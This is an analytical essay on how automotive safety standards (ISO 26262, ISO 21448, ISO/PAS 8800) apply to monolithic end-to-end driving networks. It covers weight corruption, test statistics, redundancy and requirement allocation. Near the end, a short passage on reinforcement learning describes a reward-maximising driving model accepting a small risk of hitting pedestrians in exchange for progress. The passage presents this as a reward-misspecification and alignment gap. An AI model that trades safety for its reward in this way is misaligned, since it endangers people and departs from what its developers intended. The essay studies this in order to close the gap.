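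Another version of the reply treats the weights as data instead of software. ISO 26262 defines calibration data as parameter values that engineers apply after the software build, such as an engine's idle speed. A network's weights fit this description. Part 6 has a normative annex on software configuration, so a team could develop the inference software (the program that performs the network's calculations) as ordinary code and manage the weights under the annex. This would help the team control which version of the weights is in which car, but it would not help them show that the weights are correct, because engineers cannot specify the right value for an individual weight as they can for an idle speed.

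### A flipped bit in the weights

Much of a driverless car remains outside the network. The cameras, lidar, computers, operating system, inference software and brakes all have their own specifications, and ISO 26262 applies to them in full. The camera must still deliver each image within 0.05 s, and the brakes must reach full force within 0.20 s of a command. Engineers can also specify the inference software exactly, because for a given image and weights it must return the same numbers as a reference calculation, apart from small rounding differences.

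Random hardware faults can affect the network too, because its weights are stored in the computer's memory. Suppose a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. If a cosmic ray flips its lowest bit, the weight becomes about 0.50000006, and the trajectory hardly changes. If it flips the highest bit of the exponent, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can dominate the rest of the calculation and make the trajectory unusable.

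ISO's guidelines describe how a fault leads to an error and an error to a failure. Here, the fault is the disturbed memory cell, the error is the wrong weight, and the failure is the missing braking command. The network's failure is in turn a fault at the level of the whole item and could violate the safety goal for pedestrians.

The usual countermeasures against a corrupted weight work without anyone knowing what the weight does. Memory with error-correcting codes can repair a single flipped bit, and a checksum can reveal larger changes. If the weights are fixed while the car is driving, any difference from the stored original is an error. Salay and colleagues similarly regard a neuron that randomly changes its connections as a conventional fault in the software that runs the network.

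Engineers can also measure how sensitive the network is to such errors. Salay and Czarnecki suggest randomly altering the weights as a form of fault injection. A team could flip thousands of bits one at a time, replay the pedestrian scene after each change, and count how often the car brakes too late. The team would need this kind of evidence to leave some weights unprotected, but not if it protected them all.

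### A wrong output with nothing broken

Even with every weight intact, the network can miss a pedestrian in low sun, and the car can fail to brake. This can happen when the camera, memory, processor and inference software all meet their specifications and the network computes exactly the function that training produced.

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, which engineers usually define as a failure or unintended behaviour of an item with respect to its design intent. If the design intent is "brake for pedestrians", missing a pedestrian seems to qualify. Salay and colleagues partly support this reading. They treat defects in a network's structure, learning algorithm or training set as faults, and argue that engineers can analyse the resulting failures like those of any other software. Pavlitska and colleagues apply the standard's hazard analysis to five limitations of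 neural networks, including poor generalization and slow computation, as if these were malfunctions. Their safety goal for slow computation, for example, is that perception information must arrive within safety-critical deadlines.

Treating a missed pedestrian as a malfunction helps a team identify the hazard but often doesn't lead to a repair. ISO 26262 expects developers to find and correct the mistake behind a systematic software fault. Sometimes they can do this for a network, for example when annotators have labelled pedestrians as road signs. But a network can also miss pedestrians when no one has made an identifiable mistake. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that developers design learned components knowing they will sometimes fail. There may be no faulty code to correct or broken component to replace, and ISO 26262 does not cover nominal performance.

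Engineers usually cite an ASIL D target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. Suppose, for illustration, that a car has to brake for ten pedestrians an hour and its network misses one in 10,000. The car would then miss a pedestrian about once every 1,000 hours. That rate is 100,000 times the hardware target, so even perfect hardware would leave the risk almost unchanged.

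Most of the remaining safety work therefore belongs under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. ISO 26262 is still necessary, because even a network that performs well in tests cannot drive safely if the computer corrupts its weights or the brakes do not respond to its commands.

### Proposals to change the standard

Salay and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the standard should state the purpose of a technique instead of prescribing its details. For instance, the rule about variable names is meant to make code easier to understand, so the standard could require an accepted way of improving clarity and let developers of learned components choose one that suits them. This would reduce the bias toward conventional programming languages, but it would not provide the stable components that Salay and colleagues consider necessary.

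The second edition followed in December 2018. The main changes listed in its foreword include requirements for trucks and motorcycles and guidance on semiconductors and model-based development, but nothing on machine learning.

More recent proposals mostly add to the standard's process. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* keeps the standard's existing structure and offers measures for standards bodies to consider, which would supplement the controllability rating for driverless cars. One of these measures, transferability, rates how reliably a car can hand over from its main driving function to a dedicated fallback before harm occurs, on a scale from T0 (best) to T3.

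Under the proposal, a team would base the class on the lower confidence bound of the measured success rate. If the fallback succeeds in all of 300 independent trials, the team could claim a success rate of at least about 99% with 95% confidence. The team would then compare the measured class with the one claimed in the design. If the design claimed T1 but trials with blocked road shoulders supported only T2, the team would have to qualify the claim, run more trials or restrict the operational design domain. These measurements do not require the driving network to be divided into parts, so they could work for a monolithic model, but only if the car also has a separate fallback.

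*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) builds on AMLAS, an existing framework for constructing assurance cases for machine learning, and applies to components that learn by trial and reward. The paper cites Salay and colleagues' work as an attempt to adapt ISO 26262. Under AMLAS, developers instead argue that a learned component is safe within its wider system and operating conditions. The argument is still about a component, so if one network does all the driving, the argument would have to cover the whole driving function at once.

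ISO has begun revising ISO 26262. DIN gives 21 October 2024 as the start of work on a new Part 6. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition of Part 6 in 2024, so that edition remains current but is listed as "to be revised". ISO lists the new Part 7, on production and operation, as a second working draft.

In January 2024, UL expected the third edition of ISO 26262 to keep the existing requirements and make Part 6 more applicable to machine learning. It also expected an expanded Annex C on configuring machine learning, new guidance on training data, and alignment with ISO/PAS 8800. Work on the new Part 6 began about nine months later, so the draft may differ. The changes UL described would help a team document a network's weights and data, but they do not include new rules for architecture or integration testing, which a monolithic model would also need.

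## Does ISO 21448 need to know which element was insufficient?

ISO 21448 uses a chain of causes and effects to describe how a missed pedestrian can lead to an injury even when nothing in the car is broken. One version of this chain includes a particular element, while another leads directly to the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

### From low sun to an injury

The chain begins when a triggering condition, such as low sun, activates a functional insufficiency. ISO's examples of insufficiencies include a specification that leaves out an uncommon road sign and a sensor whose range is too short.

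If the insufficiency is in an element, it first causes an output insufficiency, meaning that the element passes on information that is wrong, late or missing. This output insufficiency, alone or combined with those of other elements, can make the vehicle behave hazardously. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead. The car brakes unnecessarily, but this harms someone only if, for example, another car is following too closely to stop.

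ISO's notes also allow a shorter causal sequence, in which a triggering condition activates an insufficiency at the vehicle level, which leads to hazardous behaviour without an output insufficiency in between. The table applies both sequences to the car travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian appears 25 m ahead.

| Step | Route through an element | Vehicle-level route |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Low sun behind the pedestrian | Low sun behind the pedestrian |
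| Functional insufficiency | The camera detector cannot separate people from glare | The car does not brake reliably for people in glare |
| Output insufficiency | The object list reaches the planner without the pedestrian | No such step |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car is not braking fully after 0.93 s | The car is not braking fully after 0.93 s |
| Harm | The car hits the pedestrian | The car hits the pedestrian |

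The standard's scope is slightly narrower than its notes. It mentions only insufficiencies of specification at the vehicle level and attributes performance insufficiencies to elements. A network that misses people in glare has a performance insufficiency, so on a strict reading the team has to name an element. It can name the whole network, with the wrong trajectory as the output insufficiency. This differs very little from attributing the insufficiency to the vehicle, because the car follows the trajectory. ISO's braking example is no more precise, as it attributes the insufficiency to the braking system as a whole and mentions inaccurate perception only as a possible explanation.

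The choice of route matters more when the team wants to fix the problem. Clause 8 of the standard covers both modifications to the system and restrictions on what it may do. If engineers know that the camera detector is insufficient, they can improve it or add a lidar detector that glare does not affect. If they know only that the car fails in glare, they can still restrict the function, for example by limiting the speed to 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) whenever the car drives toward a low sun. The braking distance then falls from 12.1 m to 4.3 m, and the time available before full braking rises from 0.93 s to about 2.5 s:

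(25 − 4.3) / 8.3 ≈ 2.5 s

The car can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, so the restriction does not depend on the network. However, the extra time helps only if the network detects the pedestrian late. If it never detects the pedestrian, the car still hits them, but at a lower speed.

### Sense, plan and act

ISO 21448 uses a Sense-Plan-Act model to describe a driving system. Sensing turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings, planning decides what the car should do, and acting carries out the decision through the steering, drive and brakes. The clause that presents this model is behind ISO's paywall, but the headings of later clauses follow the same division. Clause 7.3 has one section on the insufficiencies and triggering conditions of planning algorithms and another on those of sensors and actuators.

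Clause 10 then lists separate verification of sensing, planning and actuation before verification of the integrated system. The example tests in the table show how much of this sequence a team could apply to a monolithic model.

| Clause | Example with a modular stack | Example with a monolithic model |
|---|---|---|
| 10.3 Sensing | Test the cameras and lidar, and score the object list | Test the cameras and lidar only |
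| 10.4 Planning | Give the planner correct object lists and check its trajectories | No separate planner to test |
| 10.5 Actuation | Check that the brakes carry out commands | Same test |
| 10.6 Integrated system | Drive the whole car through known scenarios | Same test |

The planning test is the biggest loss. With a modular stack, an engineer can add the missed pedestrian to the object list by hand and check whether the planner brakes. If it doesn't, better perception would not have prevented the collision. With a monolithic model, the closest equivalent is to replay the scene in simulation without the sun, as in the zebra-crossing example. If the car now brakes, the sun must have affected its behaviour, but the result doesn't show whether the network failed to recognise the pedestrian or recognised them and chose the wrong trajectory.

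This division was common in the industry before ISO published the standard. Eleven companies, including BMW, Volkswagen and Baidu, contributed to *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a guide by Wood, Robbel and colleagues (2019). The guide separates perceiving objects, predicting their behaviour, planning a path and executing it, and covers verification element by element. An appendix discusses using deep neural networks to implement safety-related elements. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a similar practice of using test scenarios to represent potential insufficiencies in perception, planning and execution.

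For Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into verifiable performance for each component. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) criticises the standard for being vague about how to do this. The paper describes the safety framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The framework relies on a redundant design in which engineers can identify and measure the uncertainties in each component.

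The standard also organises the work around scenarios, which it sorts into four areas according to whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses at noon and the car stops | Area 2: the team has found that the car fails in low sun |
| Unknown | Area 4: an untested situation that the car would handle | Area 3: an untested situation in which the car would fail |

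The aim is to make areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing can move the low-sun scenario from area 3 to area 2, and an effective modification can then move it to area 1. Clause 10 covers known hazardous scenarios and clause 11 covers unknown ones. The methods recommended for clause 11 include exploring scenarios on real roads and testing a fleet over a long period. Both are applied to the whole car and work for any architecture.

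The summary of ISO's new working draft keeps the wording about vehicle-level specifications and elements. It is still unclear whether the revision, which DIN lists as starting on 14 October 2025, will keep the separate verification clauses.

### When one insufficiency is enough

In ISO 21448, a single-point functional insufficiency leads directly to hazardous behaviour once a triggering condition activates it. A multiple-point functional insufficiency does so only in conjunction with insufficiencies of other elements.

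In the car with separate camera and lidar detectors, either of which can trigger the brakes, the camera detector's weakness in low sun is a multiple-point insufficiency, because the car fails to brake only if the lidar detector also misses the person. If a monolithic model alone decides how to drive, no other element can supply a missing braking command, so any insufficiency of the model that produces a dangerous trajectory is single-point by ISO's definition. This is true even if the model receives both camera and lidar data, because the same network interprets both.

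A modular stack can have single-point insufficiencies too. If its only planner misjudges a gap in traffic, having two good detectors does not help. The modular stack's advantage comes from redundancy, which a team can design into it but cannot assume exists inside a monolithic model. A developer can add redundancy outside a monolithic model with a safety layer, provided that the layer does not fail in the same situations as the model.

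A supervising driver provides another defence. In ISO's example of a Level 2 highway system, an insufficiency in sensing produces a wrong trajectory. This causes harm only if the driver is also inattentive and the driver-monitoring camera fails to deal with the inattention. The sensing insufficiency still leads directly to hazardous behaviour, but the driver can often prevent the harm, a protection that a driverless car lacks.

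### The cost of testing only the whole car

Suppose a team wants to show that its car fails to brake for fewer than 1 in 10 million pedestrians who require it to stop. An annex to ISO 21448 contains an example of how to calculate the length of such a test. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, give the rule as:

test length = −ln(α) / acceptable rate

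Here α is the largest acceptable chance that a car worse than the target passes the test. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is about 3. The annex calculates a driving distance, but the same rule works for encounters with pedestrians:

3 / (1 / 10,000,000) = 30 million encounters without a miss

If the car has to brake for ten pedestrians an hour, as in the earlier example, the test takes 3 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars driving ten hours a day would need more than eight years. If the car misses once, it fails, and the team cannot then extend the test, because that would give an unsafe car another chance to pass. If the team had planned from the start to allow one miss, it would have needed about 47 million encounters.

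The calculation changes if the car has two independent channels, each able to trigger the brakes. If the first misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians and the second misses 1 in 10,000, both will miss the same pedestrian once in 10 million encounters, but the team can test each channel separately.

| What the team wants to show | Required rate | Test length at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The whole car brakes reliably | Below 1 in 10 million | About 30 million encounters |
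| The first channel detects reliably | Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 encounters |
| The second channel detects reliably | Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 encounters |

The same encounters can count for both channels, so the fleet could finish in three days. This comparison slightly overstates the reduction in testing, because two results at 95% confidence guarantee only 90% when combined. Testing each channel at 97.5% restores the overall 95% and raises the test lengths to about 3,700 and 37,000 encounters, but the reduction is still very large.

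The saving depends on independence. If 1% of the first channel's misses also defeat the second, the joint rate is:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

This is 100 times the target, yet both channels could pass their separate tests. Testing for independence takes at least as many encounters as testing the whole car. The team would have to show that the second channel misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians the first channel missed, which requires about 30,000 such cases. The first channel misses one pedestrian per 1,000 encounters, so collecting those cases would take 30 million encounters.

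In practice, engineers have to justify independence partly from what they know about the channels, for example that sunlight affects a camera differently from a radar. Werling and colleagues give an example with three sensors, in which the car brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If the misses are independent, the estimated chance that the combined system fails is about 1 in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data.

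Even different types of sensor can fail together. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes have trouble distinguishing stationary objects from the background. Their framework therefore includes a statistical model of shared causes instead of multiplying the failure rates. They also train the channels on separate datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. A team with a monolithic model cannot make these arguments about its network's internals unless it can identify separate channels there.

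Redundancy is not the only way to shorten a test. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, separate how often obstacles appear from how often the car fails to respond to them:

collisions per km = obstacles per km × chance of hitting each obstacle

The team's target is fewer than one collision per million kilometres, with 90% confidence. They can meet it by showing that the car encounters fewer than one obstacle per 1,000 km and misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. If both true rates are half these limits, about 16,000 encounters and 26,500 km of road data give the team at least an 80% chance of passing each test. Showing that the car meets the target through driving alone would require 2.3 million km without a collision under the rule from the annex.

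Vaicenavicius and colleagues measure misses in the perception system, but their equation needs only the chance that the car hits an obstacle. A team with a monolithic model could therefore use it, as long as the test encounters resemble those on real roads. The figure of 30 million encounters already reflects the reduction in testing that comes from counting pedestrians instead of kilometres.

Betschinske and colleagues compare ten ways to reduce road testing and rate each on whether it works without knowledge of the system's internal structure. Redundancy requires that knowledge, but calculations based on exposure, controllability and severity do not. They conclude that none of the methods they found can fully replace road testing.

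For a supervised system, the amount of driving needed to test only the whole car can be acceptable. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because the driver can usually correct the failure. By the same rule, 3,000 hours without a failure would be enough at 95% confidence. Losing the ability to test redundant channels separately is therefore a much bigger problem for driverless cars than for driver assistance.

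### Searching for unknown scenarios

One view is that ISO 21448 suits end-to-end models because it is based on scenarios. Hazard identification starts from the vehicle's behaviour, and ISO's examples of validation targets include an endurance run without hazardous behaviour. Neither requires the driving software to have separable parts.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) generates scenarios as files that a simulator can run, and counts a scenario as a triggering condition if the system violates a safety constraint during the run. A developer could apply this test unchanged to a monolithic model. However, ISO 21448 defines a triggering condition as a specific condition within a scenario. If a simulated car hits a pedestrian in low sun on a wet road beside a parked van, the file contains all these conditions but does not show which of them contributed to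 the collision.

Experiments on the whole car can separate them. Werling and colleagues describe factor screening, in which engineers vary several conditions and measure the effect on performance. In their example, a team measures how far away a sensor channel detects a vehicle that partly blocks the lane, while varying the vehicle's offset, its orientation, the test car's speed and the rain. In the simulated data, orientation has a strong effect at high speed but none at low speed. Changing one factor at a time misses this effect, even with 100 results, because that design varies orientation only at low speed. Testing all 16 combinations six times each finds it with 96 results.

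A team could use the same experimental design for a monolithic model by measuring when the whole car starts braking. It would still have to choose which factors to test. Twenty factors at two levels each give more than a million combinations. Efficient experimental designs test only a fraction of these, but they depend on assumptions about which factors can interact. Werling and colleagues draw up the initial list of factors from expert knowledge and the software's design, but a monolithic network's design provides little help in choosing them.

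The opposing view is that engineers cannot search for unknown hazardous scenarios without a model of the system's parts. Once a team knows that a camera detector fails to detect people in glare, it can predict similar trouble at tunnel exits and on wet roads that reflect headlights. If it knows only that the car once failed in low sun, it has less reason to look there. Vaicenavicius and colleagues argue that engineers who understand how a system works may be able to predict some rare combinations of conditions from less extreme events. They warn that "brute force testing" may be the only way to find such combinations for black-box systems.

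Scenario testing does not yet have a clear stopping point. Betschinske and colleagues found several measures of how well a set of scenarios covers real driving, but no specific thresholds for sufficient coverage. They also report that a system's behaviour does not always change smoothly between neighbouring test cases. A car that stops for a pedestrian with the sun at 5° and at 15° above the horizon might fail to stop at 10°. Modular stacks have the same problem, but their engineers can at least check the object list for signs that detection is getting worse.

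A search is still possible without knowledge of the parts. Engineers can record how closely a car passes pedestrians and fit a statistical distribution to the closest cases to estimate how often it would hit someone. In work cited by the same review, Åsljung and colleagues applied this method to ordinary driving data. Their collision estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than the rule in the annex, although the results depended heavily on how they measured closeness. The method can work for a monolithic model because the distance to a pedestrian can be measured without looking inside the model. It is least reliable for failures that occur without near misses, as when a network keeps a safe distance from every pedestrian it recognises but drives straight at one it does not recognise.

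## What does ISO/PAS 8800 allocate, and to what?

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level, so a team starts using it only after allocating safety requirements to an AI system.

### From the vehicle to the AI model

An AI system is an element with one or more AI components. A component can be an AI model, such as a trained neural network with its weights, or software that prepares the model's inputs or processes its outputs. The larger system that contains the AI system, along with the sensors and brakes, is called the encompassing system.

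The full clauses of ISO/PAS 8800 are behind ISO's paywall, but *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists many of their requirements. This worked example, published by the British standards body BSI, follows a traffic-sign detector through the life cycle. The team first refines the allocated requirements into AI safety requirements, each of which must trace to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. In the design phase, the team allocates the AI safety requirements to AI components.

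In the modular stack from the earlier example, perception has 0.50 s to report a pedestrian to the planner. If perception is the AI system, the team could refine this limit into a minimum share of images in which the detection network must find a pedestrian at 25 m, including in low sun. The component that prepares the images could be required to reject any that are too dark or too noisy. Hawkins describes a component like this and notes that a rejected image could trigger a safe state in the encompassing system.

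*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists further inputs to the refinement, including safety analyses, the definition of the input space, and insufficiencies that appear in operation. Its example starts from system requirements under ISO 21448 and derives AI safety requirements for a module that detects whether the car is inside its operational design domain.

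If the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them only for part of its input space, its developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the encompassing system. Those engineers can then restrict the function or add another safeguard.

Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk and assigned verifiable error rates to the AI component. They find ISO 21448 vague about how to do this breakdown, so a team with a Level 3 system may have no error-rate target to refine.

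### Where the boundary runs in a battery

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) shows how the documents divide a real system, using a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the battery can be overcharged, overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. ISO 21448 isn't needed because the system has no complex sensors such as cameras.

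ISO 26262 covers the complete item, all elements without AI, and any AI component that is not an AI model. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the models inside it. The table applies the same division to a car with a monolithic driving model.

| Level | Battery | Monolithic driving model | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Vehicle function that uses the estimate | Complete driving function, from sensors to brakes | ISO 26262 |
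| Element without AI | Monitor that checks voltage and temperature | Brakes, and a safety layer if there is one | ISO 26262 |
| AI system | Charge estimator | Network with its input and output processing | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Component that is not a model | Software that scales the inputs | Software that corrects the images | ISO 26262 |
| AI model | Trained network | Trained network | ISO/PAS 8800 |

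Because the monitor can block an estimate outside the safe range, engineers can allocate safety requirements to it, and it is a simple, conventional component that they know how to develop to a high integrity level. Skoglund and colleagues call this monitor a safety cage and propose it as the natural interface between work under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. They add that it must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the network. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements stay allocated to the network.

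In their own case, the network does keep some. For example, an estimate can stick at a plausible value, and they assign detecting such failures partly to the AI side. They have not yet evaluated how well the monitor works.

They did test the network by fixing single bits of its voltage, current and temperature inputs at 0 or 1. A fixed bit can turn a scaled voltage of 0.4 into 1.6. Voltage errors changed the estimate most. When they fixed bits at 0, the temperature data changed the most of the three inputs but affected the estimate least. An engineer could not have predicted this from the size of the input errors alone, because training determines how much weight the network gives each input.

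This kind of fault injection also works for a monolithic driving model, but the monitor is harder to transfer. The battery network outputs one number, and voltage and temperature are enough to show when that number is dangerous. A monitor for a driving model needs its own perception, because whether a trajectory is dangerous depends on where the pedestrians are.

### Requirements that presuppose parts

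Several of the requirements that Hawkins reports refer to components or architectural elements. The wording of most of these lets a team do less when the AI system has few separable parts.

| Requirement | Wording that loosens it | What a team could do with a monolithic model |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate AI safety requirements to AI components | An AI system may have a single component | Allocate nearly all of them to the network |
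| Test the AI components and the integrated AI system | Only components "that can be tested stand-alone" | Test the network as a whole |
| Analyse the AI system's outputs and its architectural elements | Elements only "where reasonably practicable" | Analyse the trajectories |
| Define measures that ensure the requirements are met | Architectural measures, development measures or both | Rely mainly on training and data |
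| Integrate components hierarchically into larger ones | None | Join the network to its input and output processing |

The phrase "where reasonably practicable" matters most for end-to-end models. ISO 26262 offers fault trees and FMEA to trace failures through the architecture. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a team could argue that analysing the inside of a monolithic network is not reasonably practicable and analyse only the trajectories it outputs. This would satisfy the wording, but the team would still not know why a trajectory was wrong.

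The integration requirement has no such exception. The team has to specify how it combines components step by step into larger ones to form the complete AI system, and verify that the result matches the architectural design. For a monolithic model, this requirement covers only the software around the network, which is also the weakness of integration testing under ISO 26262.

ISO/PAS 8800 also takes its methods for choosing component tests from Part 6 of ISO 26262. One method is to divide the inputs into equivalence classes and test examples from each. This works when the software handles all the inputs in a class the same way. Engineers can check this in the code of a conventional brake controller but not in a driving network, which may fail on an input that lies between two test cases it passes, as in the earlier example with the angle of the sun.

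The document also requires evidence to support confidence that the AI system has no unintended functionality. In conventional software, code that no requirements-based test reaches can be a sign of such functionality. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, point out that this check is ineffective for a typical neural network, because a single random input can run most of the code. The team would have to look for unintended behaviour in other ways, such as testing unusual scenes.

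### Tracing an error to its cause

ISO proposes a causal model for the sources of functional insufficiencies in an AI system, and uses it to derive both safety requirements and risk reduction measures. The clause on root cause classes is paywalled, but Skoglund and colleagues, who base their account on the document, name the AI safety requirements, the datasets and the model's design as possible sources of an AI error.

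If the driving network misses a pedestrian in low sun, the team may have left glare out of the requirements, collected too few images of people in glare, or chosen a network that shrinks the images until a distant person covers only a few pixels. All three explanations can apply to a network without a separate pedestrian detector. Werling and colleagues observe that ISO/PAS 8800 moves the focus of safety work from the implementation to data and tools, and the causal model fits that description.

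This makes ISO/PAS 8800 easier to apply to a monolithic model than the analyses in ISO 26262. However, identifying the cause of a failure is still difficult. The team could add images of people in glare and retrain the network, but even if the failure stopped, this would not prove that a lack of such images had caused it, because retraining can change the network in other ways.

Annex C contains a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning. Its text is also paywalled, and it is informative, so it gives guidance without adding requirements. According to the contents list in ISO's August 2024 draft, about one page covers Part 4 (system development) and about six cover Part 6 (software). The headings do not mention Part 9, which contains the rules for ASIL decomposition and dependent failures. Annex F covers how to identify software units within neural networks, which matters if a team wants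 to apply Part 6 below the level of the whole network.

According to Hawkins, ISO 26262 still covers random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults", such as a programming error in the software that runs the network.

### When the AI system does all the driving

Now let the AI system be the whole driving function between the sensors and the brakes. In the example, the car has 0.93 s before full braking must begin. The camera needs 0.05 s to deliver an image, the brakes need 0.20 s, and the team keeps 0.08 s in reserve:

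0.93 − 0.05 − 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.60 s

The AI system then receives a requirement to command full braking within 0.60 s of the first image that shows a pedestrian in the car's path. This is the safety goal's time limit minus the camera and brake delays. The team cannot divide the 0.60 s among detection, prediction and planning, because the network has no such components.

Neither ISO's public introduction nor the requirements Hawkins lists forbid this. ISO states that the document is not restricted to specific AI methods or vehicle functions, and a monolithic model clearly has safety requirements allocated to it. The team would also have to justify that the chosen technology can meet those requirements, and an assessor could object to that justification. With one large requirement on one large component, the justification has to cover driving as a whole.

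The error rate causes a similar problem. Hawkins's example starts with an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and ends with a requirement to detect signs in 95% of video frames. By the rule from the annex to ISO 21448, about 60 independent frames without a miss would support that figure with 95% confidence. By the same rule, a monolithic model that must miss no more than 1 in 10 million pedestrians needs about 30 million encounters without a miss.

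The comparison overstates the modular system's advantage, because the team still has to show that 95% per frame is good enough for the vehicle. Consecutive frames are similar, so a sign hidden in one is often hidden in the next. Even so, the refinement gives the team a component requirement to test and an explicit assumption to examine.

A developer could refine the requirement by driving conditions instead of by parts. ISO/PAS 8800 allows AI safety requirements that address triggering conditions, so the developer could write separate ones for low sun, rain and fog. Thomas and Conrad describe a more detailed version, in which engineers divide the operational design domain into many "micro operational design domains". Each has its own requirement, which the engineers check against the training data and in tests. Thomas and Conrad discuss perception systems for trains, but the approach needs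 only a system's inputs and outputs, so it could also work for a monolithic driving model.

Four levels each of rain, fog and glare give 64 combinations. To show that the network misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in each, the team would need about 3,000 encounters per combination, or 192,000 in total. Testing each combination would reveal a weakness in heavy rain that an overall average might hide. But if the network misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in every combination, it also misses 1 in 1,000 overall. Dividing the conditions therefore makes the requirements more specific but, unlike adding redundant channels, doesn't make the target easier to reach.

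The reporting duty is also less useful when the AI system does all the driving. If a sign detector performs poorly in fog, engineers can compensate elsewhere in the encompassing system, for example with map data. For a weakness in a system that does all the driving, their main options are restrictions, such as the low-sun speed limit from the earlier example, and a separate safety layer.

### Models that learn from rewards

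The document's detailed guidance on deriving requirements is for supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct answer. It fills about ten of the fifteen pages in the clause on AI safety requirements, and the contents list shows no equivalent for reinforcement learning. The example argument in the 2024 draft is also a pattern for supervised learning.

Developers first train many end-to-end models by supervised learning to reproduce recorded human driving. They treat the driver's trajectory as the correct answer and can measure how closely the model follows it, but this metric may not match the safety requirement. A model could stay within 10 cm of the human trajectory on average and still brake too late for the one pedestrian in the recording.

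Some developers continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in a simulator and receives rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones, with no correct trajectory to compare with. Suppose the model gains 1 point for each metre of progress and loses 1,000 points for hitting a pedestrian. A 0.1% chance of hitting a pedestrian then lowers the score by 1 point on average, so a model that maximises its score would accept that risk if it gained more than one metre of progress. The rewards have this effect even though nobody wrote "accept a 0.1% risk" as a requirement.

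Hawkins reports that AI models must be trained with a training dataset and evaluated with a validation dataset. In reinforcement learning, the scenes depend on what the model does during training, so there may be no fixed training dataset to specify in advance. A team could record the simulated drives, but the recording would only show which scenes the model trained on, and the team would not have chosen them beforehand. The team should therefore trace its safety requirements to the rewards and the simulator as well as to the data.

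The closest topic in ISO/PAS 8800 is alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues what its developers intended. The 2024 draft has a section called "Alignment of intention" that is about a page or less. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) reports that the published document gives value alignment only a few short sections, and finds the document's solutions incomplete for large language models in vehicles. Driving models trained with rewards, which that assessment does not cover, raise a related problem because a reward can also fail to express what the developers wanted. The AMLAS-based work on reinforcement learning could help fill the gap, although it too was written for components.

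### ISO/TS 5083 and the planned standard

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, could provide more specific guidance on driving. ISO published this Technical Specification in April 2025, four months after ISO/PAS 8800. According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems. Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023) gives the annex's draft title as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI – application to automated driving systems".

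Annex B is paywalled, so it is unclear whether the annex addresses an AI system that does all the driving. A developer of such a system should check the annex before relying on the general wording of ISO/PAS 8800.

ISO/PAS 8800 has been due for revision since 10 February 2026. ISO first planned to replace it with a two-part specification but abandoned both parts. The work continues as a planned full standard, ISO 8800. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to contain the AI safety life cycle as well as the general requirements, which later parts can refine for specific AI methods.

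This structure could help developers of end-to-end models because there would be less reason to base the general requirements on supervised learning, and a later part could cover reinforcement learning or jointly trained driving systems. However, ISO has not announced a part on either topic, and the published scope does not indicate whether the new standard will keep the requirements for allocation to components and step-by-step integration.

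## Can separate parts be identified inside a trained driving network?

Annex F of ISO/PAS 8800 is an informative annex titled "Identification of software units within NN-based systems" (NN means neural network). It is about three pages long, according to ISO's contents list for the published edition. ISO's August 2024 draft also had a section of about one page, G.2.2, titled "Identifying software units within AI architectures". The published contents list does not show sections within annexes, so G.2.2 may have changed since. Both texts are paywalled and only their titles are public, so it is unclear what method they propose.

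The titles suggest that engineers can find units in at least some systems that use neural networks, but they don't indicate how small those units can be. An "NN-based system" also contains ordinary software, so a method could count the image correction as one unit and the whole network as another.

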